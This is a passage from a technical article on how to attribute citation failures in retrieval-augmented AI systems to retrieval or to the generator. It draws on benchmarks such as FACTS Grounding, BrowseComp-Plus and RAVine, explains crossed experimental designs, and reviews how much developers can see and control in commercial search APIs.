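For six of these runs, assessors also judged by hand how complete the answers to 22 requests were. They counted how many essential facts each answer fully stated and how many of the request's subtopics it covered.

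| Run | Team | Citation support (weighted precision) | Essential facts stated | Subtopics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | WING-II | 0.84 | 6% | 16% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | IDACCS | 0.79 | 19% | 40% |
| wingii-3-rl-refined | WING-II | 0.69 | 18% | 36% |
| wingii-v3-gpt | WING-II | 0.58 | 21% | 40% |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | IDACCS | 0.48 | 29% | 57% |
| IDACCSabstrct-gpt4-1 | IDACCS | 0.35 | 24% | 54% |

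The run that scored highest on citation support left out nearly everything the reader needed. Its name suggests that it used no language model for at least part of the work. It may have copied sentences from the passages, which makes support easy to achieve.

The three IDACCS runs differ by 43 points in support, although their names suggest that all three used GPT-4.1. If so, the difference must have come from the team's instructions and the code around the model. Teams could also select and reorder passages before the model read them. The task therefore compares everything that happens after the search, so a gap between two teams' runs does not show that one used a better language model.

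The track's organisers submitted two runs whose names suggest that the same Qwen3 model read 20 passages in one and 50 in the other. With 50 passages, the answers stated slightly more of the essential facts (47% against 45%), but weighted precision fell from 0.57 to 0.47. An automatic judge produced these precision scores. It ranked the systems in much the same order as the human assessors but gave higher scores (0.95 against 0.84 for the top run), so scores from different judges are not comparable.

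### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, fixes the evidence more strictly. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document or a set of reviews, a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the supplied text, which can be up to 32,000 tokens long. The model has no search tool and no sources to choose between, so the benchmark measures how faithfully it writes from the supplied text, and does not score links.

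In the current version, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every response. A response fails if it contains any claim that needs support but does not get it from the document. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. The judges also fail evasive responses, such as one that says only that the company had faced challenges when the user asked why revenue fell. The sparse TREC run had benefited from the lack of such a rule.

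Cheng and colleagues report these scores alongside two other tests, the memory test described above and one in which models use a search engine:

| Model | Grounding | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
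| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead in grounding with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. That ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it does not cover the newest models.

Newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 5 points below it on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. A provider that upgrades its model without changing its search engine could therefore produce less faithful answers.

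However, the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. GPT-5 accepted 73% of the responses that people considered fully grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83%. If those rates hold for the benchmark, a model would score only about 78% even if people considered all its responses fully grounded. The published figures also imply that GPT-5 accepted about a third of the responses that people rejected, and Gemini about half. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that 30% of a model's responses contain an unsupported claim.

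Changing the judges can also change the scores by more than a better model would. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version of the benchmark with 83.6%. The second version uses the same prompts but different judges and a revised judging prompt, and no model has reached 83.6% on it. Models are unlikely to have become worse at the task over that period.

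### Similar documents from the wrong year

Seekr, a business AI company, published a small experiment in November 2026 that isolates the effect of misleading documents. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes how Ben Faircloth of Seekr gave two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. In the first condition, the model received only the statement that contained the answer. In the second, it also received similar statements from other years. In the third, it received the results of a search over all the statements.

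| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Correct statement plus similar ones | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Search over all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The correct statement was available in both of the first two conditions, so retrieval cannot have caused the drop between them. But as with the extra passages that Xiong and colleagues added, removing the other years' statements would fix the errors without changing the model, so a change to either retrieval or the model can fix these failures.

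The drop is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. If the extra statements were equally likely to help or harm, four changed answers would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so Qwen's result alone is weak evidence. Llama's is stronger, unless the net loss of eight includes several answers that improved.

The third condition changes the retrieved text, and most of the further fall came from searches that selected the wrong statement. The models did not answer every question in this condition, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with the others. They still suggest that, for these documents, search was a much larger problem than confusion between years.

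The experiment measured answers and did not check links. If a model answers a question about 2022 with a figure from the 2021 statement and links to that statement, the figure does appear on the cited page, so a judge has to compare the year as well as the number to notice the error. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result. It promotes control over which sources a model can use, and argues on its blog that removing low-value sources reduces hallucinations.

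Both models are also much older than those in current products. *NumTrace* (2026) examined claims about numbers in financial filings, made by agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Only about 2% of the scored claims had a wrong value. In other failures, the number was right but the claim described it wrongly. Of these, 64% named the wrong concept and 13% the wrong period. These agents therefore still confuse years, but they were not part of a test like Seekr's, so the results do not show how often similar documents cause this confusion.

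### Limits of a stored set

The stored text depends on the queries and retriever used to collect it. At TREC, the organisers entered a retrieval run that appears to match the pipeline behind the shared list. Its first 100 passages contained 23% of the passages that assessors judged relevant, and the best team's first 100 contained only 24%. Another search could therefore have produced a very different list of similar quality, and the generators might have ranked differently on it.

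Generators may also work best with different kinds of evidence, especially if their providers trained them with a particular search tool. A test that uses a single stored set of documents cannot show whether a generator did poorly because it is weak or because the kind of input was unfamiliar.

The third limit matters most for systems that search repeatedly. One question in the FACTS search test asks how many solo albums the person with the most followed Instagram account in 2017 had released by then. A search on the question as written may identify the person without finding the albums. A model with a search tool could then look up the albums, but a model given only the stored results has to abstain or guess. All models in that test used the same search engine, and their averages ranged from 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question.

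Holding the documents fixed can therefore hide a generator's main strength. o3 came last of the six models above on grounding, but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 points when both could search. The two tests use different questions and tasks, so search skill may not explain the whole reversal. Letting every model search the same fixed collection, as the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus does, preserves some of their search behaviour, but the models then read different text.

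Even so, if one generator's citations fail more often than another's on the same text, the generators caused the difference for those questions and documents, whichever search engine found the documents. "Generator" here includes the experimenter's instructions. A commercial product adds its own hidden instructions and search results, so the failure rate measured on a stored set of documents does not apply to the product, even if the provider lets outsiders supply documents to the same model.

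The same reasoning applies to suitability, although TREC, FACTS and Seekr did not measure it. An experimenter could give two generators the same stored mixture of official pages and blogs for each medical question. If one generator then cited blogs in 40% of its links and the other in 10%, the search could not have caused the difference. CiteTrace could not rule out the search when comparing GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, because the two models may have read different pages.

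The experiment can also narrow down the cause of a single failure. If another generator reliably cites well from the same text, a better generator would have been enough to fix the failure. That rules out a failure that only better retrieval could fix and one that needs both repairs. Better documents might also have fixed it, but testing that requires changing the documents. If every generator fails, better documents are probably necessary, though the generators may share a weakness.

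## Changing the retriever and crossing retrievers with generators

In a fixed-generator experiment, the experimenter changes what the search supplies but keeps the same generator and instructions. This shows $Y(r_1,g_0)$, the outcome of better retrieval alone. For the museum question, the experimenter adds the opening hours page to the retrieved set, runs the original generator several times, and counts how often it still links to the home page.

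### One generator, several searches

The smallest change to retrieval is to change a single document. In their study of how a model decides to cite, van Dort and Heuss chose irrelevant documents whose sentences matched the supporting ones in structure and length, so that little besides the evidence differed between the two prompts. Providers more often want to know the effect of replacing a whole search engine. A new engine changes more than the content of the results, so the experimenter has to hold constant whatever is not being tested, for example by always passing the generator five results of 500 tokens each.

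In the 2025 LiveRAG Challenge, 25 teams built different systems that all had to write their answers with the same generator, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, a small open model (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, *SIGIR 2025*). All the questions could be answered from one collection of 15 million web pages. A judge model split each answer into claims and scored each claim 1 if one of the team's retrieved passages supported it, 0 if none did, and −1 if the passages contradicted it. The teams' average scores ranged from −0.99 to 0.66.

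That range reflects more than search quality, because teams also wrote their own prompts, rewrote the questions, and chose how many passages to pass on (mostly 3 to 10, but 50 in one case). One team cut and summarised its passages so heavily that its score fell to −0.91, although it came sixth of twelve in its session for correctness. Fixing the model removes differences between models, but one model can still respond very differently to different prompts, so the winning team's paper, *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), is only partly right to argue that the fixed model introduces no variability into the results.

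Some entrants ran more controlled comparisons to choose their systems. The RMIT team used an analysis of variance to compare a grid of configurations, and *RAGtifier* (2025) compares five generation strategies, two retrievers and two rerankers. Each team also submitted the final prompts it had sent to Falcon3. Anyone with those prompts could send them to a second model to test whether the teams' ranking depends on the generator.

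### The crossed experiment

A crossed experiment runs every combination of several retrievers with several generators. With two of each, let $m_{ij}$ be the average score for retriever $i$ and generator $j$, where 0 is the weaker version and 1 the stronger. The main effect of the retriever is its average benefit over the two generators:

$$M_R=\tfrac12\big[(m_{10}-m_{00})+(m_{11}-m_{01})\big]$$

The main effect of the generator is its average benefit over the two retrievers:

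$$M_G=\tfrac12\big[(m_{01}-m_{00})+(m_{11}-m_{10})\big]$$

The interaction is the difference between the retriever's benefit with the stronger generator and its benefit with the weaker one:

$$I=m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00}$$

In the earlier example of 100 failures, better retrieval alone fixed 70, a better generator alone fixed 60, and both together fixed all 100. The interaction is therefore $100-70-60=-30$, which equals the 10 failures that needed both repairs minus the 40 that either repair alone would have fixed. The interaction equals this difference whenever no repair makes things worse, so a negative value means that more failures could be fixed by either repair than needed both. A value of zero means the two types are equally common, and there may be many of each.

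As before, better retrieval fixes 70 failures if it comes first, but only 40 if it comes after the better generator. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each stage's contribution over all orders. Retrieval gets $(70+40)/2=55$ and the generator gets $(60+30)/2=45$. These shares add up to 100, unlike the earlier 70% and 60%. With two stages, the Shapley values equal the main effects. The Shapley values are a convention for dividing the credit, because the data don't require an equal split of the failures that either repair would fix.

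### BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) is a benchmark that crossed retrievers with generators on a fixed collection of documents. It started from 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require long searches. OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages supporting each known answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking and completing the evidence. This left 830 questions and a collection of 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and about 76 misleading ones per question.

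The weakest retriever was BM25, an older method that matches words. The others, ReasonIR and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, compare numerical representations of meaning. Two open models ran with all five retrievers, and the other models ran with only BM25 and the largest Qwen3 version, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Every search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens. Each pair of figures in the table gives the BM25 result first and the Qwen3-Embedding-8B result second.

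| Model | Correct answers | Evidence found | Citation precision | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% / 70.1% | 61.7% / 79.0% | 71.8% / 83.4% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% / 63.5% | 56.6% / 73.2% | 86.7% / 91.8% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% / 42.9% | 35.5% / 52.6% | 50.8% / 60.8% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% / 36.8% | 21.3% / 47.3% | 31.9% / 52.4% | 10.0 / 9.0 |
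| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% / 36.1% | 23.0% / 50.8% | 35.1% / 58.9% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% / 35.4% | 16.4% / 36.9% | 37.0% / 58.5% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% / 33.0% | 21.5% / 40.2% | 34.2% / 51.5% | 10.6 / 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% / 28.7% | 22.8% / 35.3% | 52.1% / 64.9% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% / 10.4% | 3.1% / 7.8% | 8.9% / 20.0% | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% / 10.4% | 2.6% / 10.2% | no citations | 1.8 / 1.7 |

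The better retriever improved every measure of quality for every model. To divide the credit for better citations, take GPT-4.1 and o3:

| Citation precision | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain from better retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.0% | 58.5% | 21.5 points |
| o3 | 86.7% | 91.8% | 5.1 points |
| Gain from better generator | 49.7 points | 33.3 points | |

The worst and best cells are 54.8 points apart. Changing the retriever accounts for 21.5 points of this gap if it is changed first, 5.1 if it is changed second, and 13.3 on average. Changing the generator accounts for 41.5 points on average. The interaction is $91.8-58.5-86.7+37.0=-16.4$ points.

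Part of that interaction is unavoidable because scores cannot exceed 100%. If the two separate gains added up, o3 with the better retriever would score 108.2%. The result also changes when the calculation uses proportions instead of percentage points. The better retriever removed 34% of GPT-4.1's wrong citations (from 63.0% to 41.5%) and 38% of o3's (from 13.3% to 8.2%), so o3 benefited slightly more by that measure. A study that reports an interaction therefore needs to specify whether it compares points or proportions.

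A crossed table also allows an analysis of variance with separate terms for search and generation, which Seo and colleagues could not perform. Across the nine models with citations, differences between generators account for 87% of the variance in average precision, the retriever for 12%, and the interaction for 2%. But these shares depend heavily on which models are included. With only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have similar precision, the retriever accounts for 94% and the generator for 5%, so someone who tested only those four could conclude that search determines citation quality.

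The precision score measures only whether a cited document is on the list of evidence for the question, so a model could score 100% while citing documents that don't support its claims. The list may also favour o3, which found many of the documents on it. o3 also appears to have cited selectively. Its citation coverage, apparently the share of answers with any citation, was 63.5% with BM25, compared with 94.9% for GPT-5.

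The size of the retriever's effect also depends on the collection. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web pages to the collection and retested two open models. The better retriever's advantage in correct answers for Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 1.7, but the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same.

### A fixed retriever does not give fixed retrieval

With the same retriever and collection, GPT-5 found 79.0% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 found 36.9%, because each model wrote its own queries and decided when to stop. When the whole question was the query, BM25 returned only 1.2% of the evidence documents in its first five results. GPT-5 found 61.7% with BM25 by searching about 23 times with its own queries, more than GPT-4.1 found with the better retriever.

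The same model can retrieve very different documents depending on its settings. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20B can reason with low, medium or high effort. With the better retriever, it made 1.9 searches per question at low effort and 23.9 at high effort, and the share of evidence it found rose from 17.4% to 49.3%.

The generator's 41.5 points in the worked example are therefore a total effect in Pearl's sense, and include the effect of better queries.

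Chen and colleagues also ran an oracle test with two of the models.

| Model | Correct with live search, better retriever | Correct with all the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 83.3% |

The gap between the two models is 25 points with live search and 10 points with the evidence supplied, so most of Qwen3-32B's weakness is in finding the evidence. It averaged less than one search per question. About 6% of its answers in the oracle test failed only because the documents did not fit in its context window.

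GPT-4.1's gain of 58 points cannot all be attributed to the retriever, because supplying the evidence also removed the misleading documents and the need to write queries, and probably restored the text cut off at 512 tokens. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, its live score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Changing the generator also helps, since GPT-5 answered 70.1% correctly with the same retriever. Supplying the evidence and changing the generator would probably each fix many of the same GPT-4.1 failures.

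An experimenter can separate query writing from answer writing by treating them as two stages:

1. Let two models search for every question with each of two retrievers, and save all the text that each search returns. This gives four retrieved sets per question.
2. Give every saved set to both models, with live search switched off, and have each write a cited answer.
3. Compare the eight combinations of retriever, query writer and answer writer.

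The comparison separates the generator's direct effect from its effect through the queries. The Shapley value then averages over six orders of replacement instead of two:

$$\phi_s=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big(\text{score after replacing }s-\text{score before replacing }s\big)$$

A model normally writes its answer with its own reasoning and search history in its context. Saved documents include neither, so a model may do worse with its own saved documents than in normal use. Comparing these results with an uninterrupted run of each model would show how much worse.

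A search tool can also affect how well a model uses evidence it has already found. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator on BrowseComp-Plus but replaced the Qwen3 retriever with ordinary commands for searching and reading files. Correct answers rose from 69.0% to 80.0%. The model often did better with the commands even when the retriever had returned some or all of the documents containing the answer. The researchers think the commands help mainly because the model can search for an exact phrase and read the lines around it. If so, changing the search tool helped the model read documents more than it helped the model find them.

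### Experiments that score support

*RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether citations support what a report says. The benchmark uses 84 questions from Bing's search logs and a collection of about 11 million web pages. The researchers crossed nine model settings with two retrievers, BM25 and an embedding model, and two context-length limits. They extracted short facts from pages that human assessors had marked as relevant and recorded which pages contained each fact. A citation counts as correct if the text before it states one of these facts and the cited page contains that fact.

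| Citation precision: embedding retriever / BM25 | 32,000-token limit | 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.5% / 17.1% | 11.8% / 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 12.1% / 11.8% | 10.3% / 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 15.1% / 12.5% | 9.6% / 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 12.6% / 14.5% | 11.9% / 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 14.2% / 18.5% | 12.0% / 12.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 14.2% / 12.7% | 6.7% / 14.7% |

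With the shorter limit, BM25 gave higher precision in four of the nine settings and lower in five. With the longer limit, it gave higher precision in eight, and the ninth scored zero with both retrievers. On BrowseComp-Plus, BM25 was the weaker retriever for every model, so the better choice depends on the questions and the collection as well as the generator. The researchers suggest that embedding search returns many similar pages, which these models struggle to tell apart.

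The low percentages should be read with some caution because a page that supports a claim counts as wrong if it is missing from the list for that fact, and the models often failed to finish a report. With 84 questions, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The models are also small open ones from 2024 and 2025. They sometimes produced correct facts that were in none of the retrieved pages, which Xu, Long and colleagues attribute to the models' internal knowledge.

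More recent experiments cross more parts of the pipeline. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (August 2026) tested five pipelines with two embedding models on questions about DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Each pipeline answered 296 questions three times with each embedding model. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, then assessed faithfulness on the same sample of questions and runs for both embedding models. Using the same sample keeps differences between questions from being mistaken for an effect of retrieval.

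Testing every combination of components soon becomes too expensive. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, considered eight parts of a pipeline with two to five options each, which gives 30,720 combinations. They estimated that testing them all would cost about $600,000 in model fees. They instead ran 167 combinations, chosen to keep the main effects measurable, and used GPT-5.1 to write every answer.

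The three changes that most improved retrieval on their own should have raised its quality by 47% in total, but a pipeline containing all three improved by only 17%. The researchers think the changes' effects partly overlapped. Selection may also have contributed to the shortfall, because the largest of many gains measured on 93 questions are likely to be overestimates. Based on the separate gains, faithfulness should have improved by 28%, and the best pipeline achieved 32%. Interactions explained less than the 20% of the variation in faithfulness that the researchers had predicted.

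Across matched pipelines, retrieval quality and faithfulness were almost uncorrelated ($r=-0.01$). This makes sense because the faithfulness score measures only whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and a generator can accurately report the contents of an irrelevant document. Better search may therefore make citations more suitable without making them more faithful. In a separate test, Levy and colleagues found that a stronger generator helped the simplest pipeline far more than the most elaborate one, which is again a negative interaction.

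### Searching more

An experimenter can also keep the generator and search tool the same and change only how much searching is allowed. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to a maximum of between 2 and 150 tool calls per research question. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

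| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline in supported facts to information overload, in which models mix up facts as they collect more text. The TREC runs with 20 and 50 passages are consistent with this explanation. But longer research may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

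The judge is another possible cause. It was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page when assessing relevance. If the same limit applied to the factual check, the judge would have marked facts from further down a page as unsupported, and a model that searches longer may use more of those facts. The tables also omit citation counts. A report based on two tool calls probably contains few citations, so the first row is less certain than the others.

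On BrowseComp-Plus, more searching was associated with more correct answers. The two results are compatible because each question in that benchmark has one short answer, whereas a research report contains many claims, each of which can fail. Allowing more searches could help a system find the right answer while making its average citation worse.

### How many runs are enough

Cited sources vary more between runs in some systems than in others. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Ronald Sielinski of IQRush sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity on nine consecutive days in February 2026. To measure the overlap between two answers to the same query, Sielinski divided the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in either. The median overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity.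 Sources also varied between runs ten minutes apart, when the pages had had little time to change.

Sielinski argues that the variation comes mainly from each platform's retrieval and ranking, because the amount of variation differs between platforms but hardly depends on how many sources an answer cites. The generators could equally produce that pattern. Someone with an open pipeline can separate the two causes by rerunning only the generator on one saved set of retrieved sources and comparing the variation with that of complete reruns.

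This is easier with a stable search service. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free one that searches fixed copies of the web, including about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22 and over 180 million from FineWeb. The same query returns the same ranking each time, so differences between runs must start in the model's queries or its answer. The service also supplies the archived text of every page for checking citations.

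Let $n$ be the number of questions, $k$ the number of runs per question, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one question. The variance of an average failure rate is then

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

Running each question more times reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both. If both variances are 0.1, running 100 questions five times each gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, whereas running 500 questions once each gives about 4 points with the same number of answers.

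If the four cells have similar and independent errors, an interaction's margin of error is twice that of a main effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many questions. With one run per cell and a failure rate of about 30%, the interaction's margin is roughly 6 points for 830 questions and 20 points for 84. Using the same questions in every cell usually narrows it. The interaction of −16.4 in the BrowseComp-Plus example is probably real, but an experiment the size of RAVine could easily miss one that large.

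Sielinski's results also suggest how far real systems depart from such formulas. Estimating a website's share of citations to within an interval 5 points wide took about 40 to 50 queries on Gemini, about 100 on Perplexity and at least 150 on SearchGPT. For SearchGPT, the interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more queries came in. Experimenters should therefore fix the number of queries in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough tends to overstate the precision.

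Adding other questions does not help to find the cause of one particular failure. If a repair lowers the chance of failure on that question from 60% to 20%, the experimenter needs about 22 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing all four combinations of retriever and generator that many times takes nearly 90 runs for a single citation.

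## What prevents these experiments on commercial systems

A provider can run all of these experiments on its own product, but outsiders usually cannot. The experiments require five separate kinds of access: seeing the text that reached the generator, replacing it, keeping it the same between runs, changing the generator, and storing and publishing the results. Every provider allows some of these and blocks others.

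The table covers the providers' APIs, which developers call from their own programs and which may behave differently from the consumer apps. It draws on current documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, xAI's *Citations*, and Perplexity's *What is the API*.

| Provider | What a developer can see | How a developer can influence the search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most queries; addresses of all pages consulted | Allow or block up to 100 sites; use stored pages only |
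| Anthropic | Queries; addresses and titles of results; page text in encrypted form | Allow or block sites; limit the number of searches |
| Google | Queries; addresses of cited pages | Add particular pages by address |
| xAI | Queries; addresses of all pages encountered | Allow or block up to 5 sites |
| Perplexity | Ranked results with text excerpts, through a separate search API | Filter by site, region or date |

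### Seeing the retrieved text

On request, OpenAI returns the URL of every page the model consulted, often including pages the answer doesn't cite. For its reasoning models, the output also shows when the model opened a page or searched within it. A researcher could use these records to check whether two OpenAI models consulted different pages for the same question, which CiteTrace could not show.

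The list of addresses does not include the text that the model received. Developers can set the amount of text from search results to low, medium or high, but none of these settings corresponds to an exact number of tokens. OpenAI also limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take in more. If the list includes the museum's page of opening hours and the answer still gives the wrong hours for Monday, an outsider can't tell whether the system left the hours out of the text it passed to the model or the model ignored them.

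The record of queries is also incomplete. In *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that five of ten search actions listed sources but no query. OpenAI acknowledges that search actions usually, but not always, include their queries. Its API reference lists a field for web search results, but its search guide describes that field only for images, so researchers cannot count on it to contain the text of web pages.

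Anthropic encrypts its search results, so researchers can read only the short quotations attached to citations. Even decrypted results would not show what Claude read if it had filtered them with code, because it then reads only the code's output. Developers can turn the filter off so that every search result enters the context window. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it no longer tests the default system.

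Google discloses less. Its API returns the queries and the cited addresses, and marks which part of the answer each address belongs to, but the entry for search results contains only the code for displaying suggested searches. So a researcher who sees Gemini cite a blog in answer to a medical question can't check whether the search also returned a hospital page.

xAI lists every source that the model encountered, whether or not the answer cites it. Its documentation is contradictory about the text of the results. According to xAI's *Tool Usage Details*, the API does not return the output of built-in tools. According to xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, it leaves the output out by default "since they can be large", but developers can ask for it. xAI last updated both pages on 10 October 2026. The option may also depend on how the developer connects. In xAI's own software kit, its name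 refers to the output of the search, whereas in the other interface it refers only to sources. A single test request should show how much text comes back.

Perplexity is the exception, because it sells search results. It says its Search API gives access to the same retrieval infrastructure as its public answer engine, with an index of hundreds of billions of pages. Each result has a title, an address and a text excerpt, and sometimes dates, according to the documentation of TanStack, a set of programming tools that connects to the service. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity unveils Search API for startups, enterprises, and agent builders* reports that at the API's September 2025 launch, a request could return up to 20 results, with a default limit of 1,024 tokens per page.

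These excerpts show what Perplexity's search returns for the researcher's query. They may differ from what Sonar, Perplexity's answering model, received for the same question, because Sonar may have searched with different words or used longer excerpts.

### Replacing the documents

Researchers can replace all the documents if they give up the built-in search. Anthropic's *Search results* explains how developers can supply their own documents, including saved ones, which Claude then cites in the same way as web results. A fixed-retrieval experiment can thus keep Claude's existing citation format. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* provides prompt instructions for making a model cite documents by reference number. xAI's *Overview* describes how developers can define their own functions for Grok, which could include a search function that returns whatever the researcher has chosen.

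A closed generator is therefore not a major obstacle to a fixed-retrieval experiment, and Chen and colleagues ran several closed models with open retrievers on BrowseComp-Plus. But outsiders cannot use this method to test the deployed combination of model and search system, such as Claude answering from Anthropic's own search results after a researcher has repaired one document.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give developers limited control over what the built-in search returns by letting them block sites. In the museum example, a researcher could block the travel blog, run the question again several times, and count how often the answer still includes the claim that the museum opens on Mondays. Unlike a comparison of finished products, this test deliberately changes the deployed system. But it does not isolate the effect of removing the blog, because the search engine may return another page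 in its place and the model may write different queries.

On Google's API, a researcher can add a page instead. Developers can combine the search tool with a tool that reads specified URLs, so the researcher could supply the page of opening hours and let Gemini search as usual. The result comes close to $Y(r_1,g_0)$, the outcome of improving retrieval alone. However, the page doesn't come from the search tool, and the model may give it more weight because the user asked for it.

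Combining built-in search with a researcher's own tools can be harder. Gemini developers could not do this in a single request until early 2026, according to Schmid's *Combine Built-in Tools and Function Calling in the Gemini Interactions API* (2026). Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling* lists the combination as a preview for Gemini 3 models only, although the search tool also works with the newer Gemini 4 Argon. In Google Cloud's version for business customers, developers can use several tools together only if all of them are search tools (*Grounding with Google Search*).

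### Keeping the documents the same

A live search would be hard to repeat even for a researcher who could see every document. Sielinski found that cited sources changed between runs only ten minutes apart. OpenAI has a setting that limits the search to stored pages, which removes one source of change. But OpenAI's guide describes no way to choose a copy of the index from a particular day, so the stored pages may change too.

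Perplexity's date filter has a similar weakness. It can exclude pages dated after 1 June, but it does not restore the index or the ranking as they were on that day. Anthropic's search tool has dated versions, such as March 2025 and March 2026, but their documented differences are in features such as filtering, and an old version may well search the current index.

Interfaces also change. xAI has deprecated Live Search, an earlier way of giving Grok access to the web. A researcher whose study depended on it could not repeat the measurements in the same way, even with the same questions.

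Anthropic's encryption does, perhaps unintentionally, give researchers a way to hold the documents constant. To continue a conversation, a developer sends the encrypted results back, and the API decrypts them and restores them to Claude's context. The same text can therefore reach Claude many times, although the researcher never reads it. This makes the following experiment possible in principle:

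1. Ask Claude to search for information on the question, but not to answer yet.
2. Save the response, including the encrypted results.
3. Send the saved response back with a request for a cited answer, and repeat this many times with further searches switched off.

Any variation among the answers would then come from the generator, because the retrieved text stays the same. The researcher could also compare two Claude models on identical text if the API accepts the saved results with a different model. Anthropic does not mention this use, so someone would have to test it. Asking Claude to search without answering may change the queries it writes.

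### Changing the generator

Changing the generator is easy if the replacement comes from the same provider. Google's search tool works with twelve Gemini models, and Anthropic's works with every Claude model. But each model still writes its own queries, as in the CiteTrace pairs.

No provider in the table offers its built-in search tool with a competitor's model through the interfaces described here, though a few other products come close. In 2025, Perplexity's paying subscribers could choose among models including GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Perplexity AI*, a 2025 copy of the Wikipedia article. The cloud company DigitalOcean uses one outside search service, Exa, for all the models it hosts. But according to its *How to Use Server-Side Tools*, it fetches whole pages through Exa only for non-Anthropic models, so a researcher comparing Claude with other models there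 should turn page fetching off.

Perplexity's Search API allows part of the fixed-generator experiment. For each question, a researcher can give Claude the results from Perplexity, then those from an open retriever, and compare the citations. At the launch price of $5 per 1,000 requests, running 20 searches for each of 830 questions would cost about $83, plus the fees for the model that writes the answers. A news search leaderboard on Hugging Face also lists Perplexity's search service separately from any answering model.

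Such an experiment can show whether Claude cites better pages with Perplexity's search results than with the open retriever's. It cannot show how Sonar would cite from the open retriever's results, or how Claude would cite from Google's, so those cells of the crossed table stay empty.

### Storing and publishing the results

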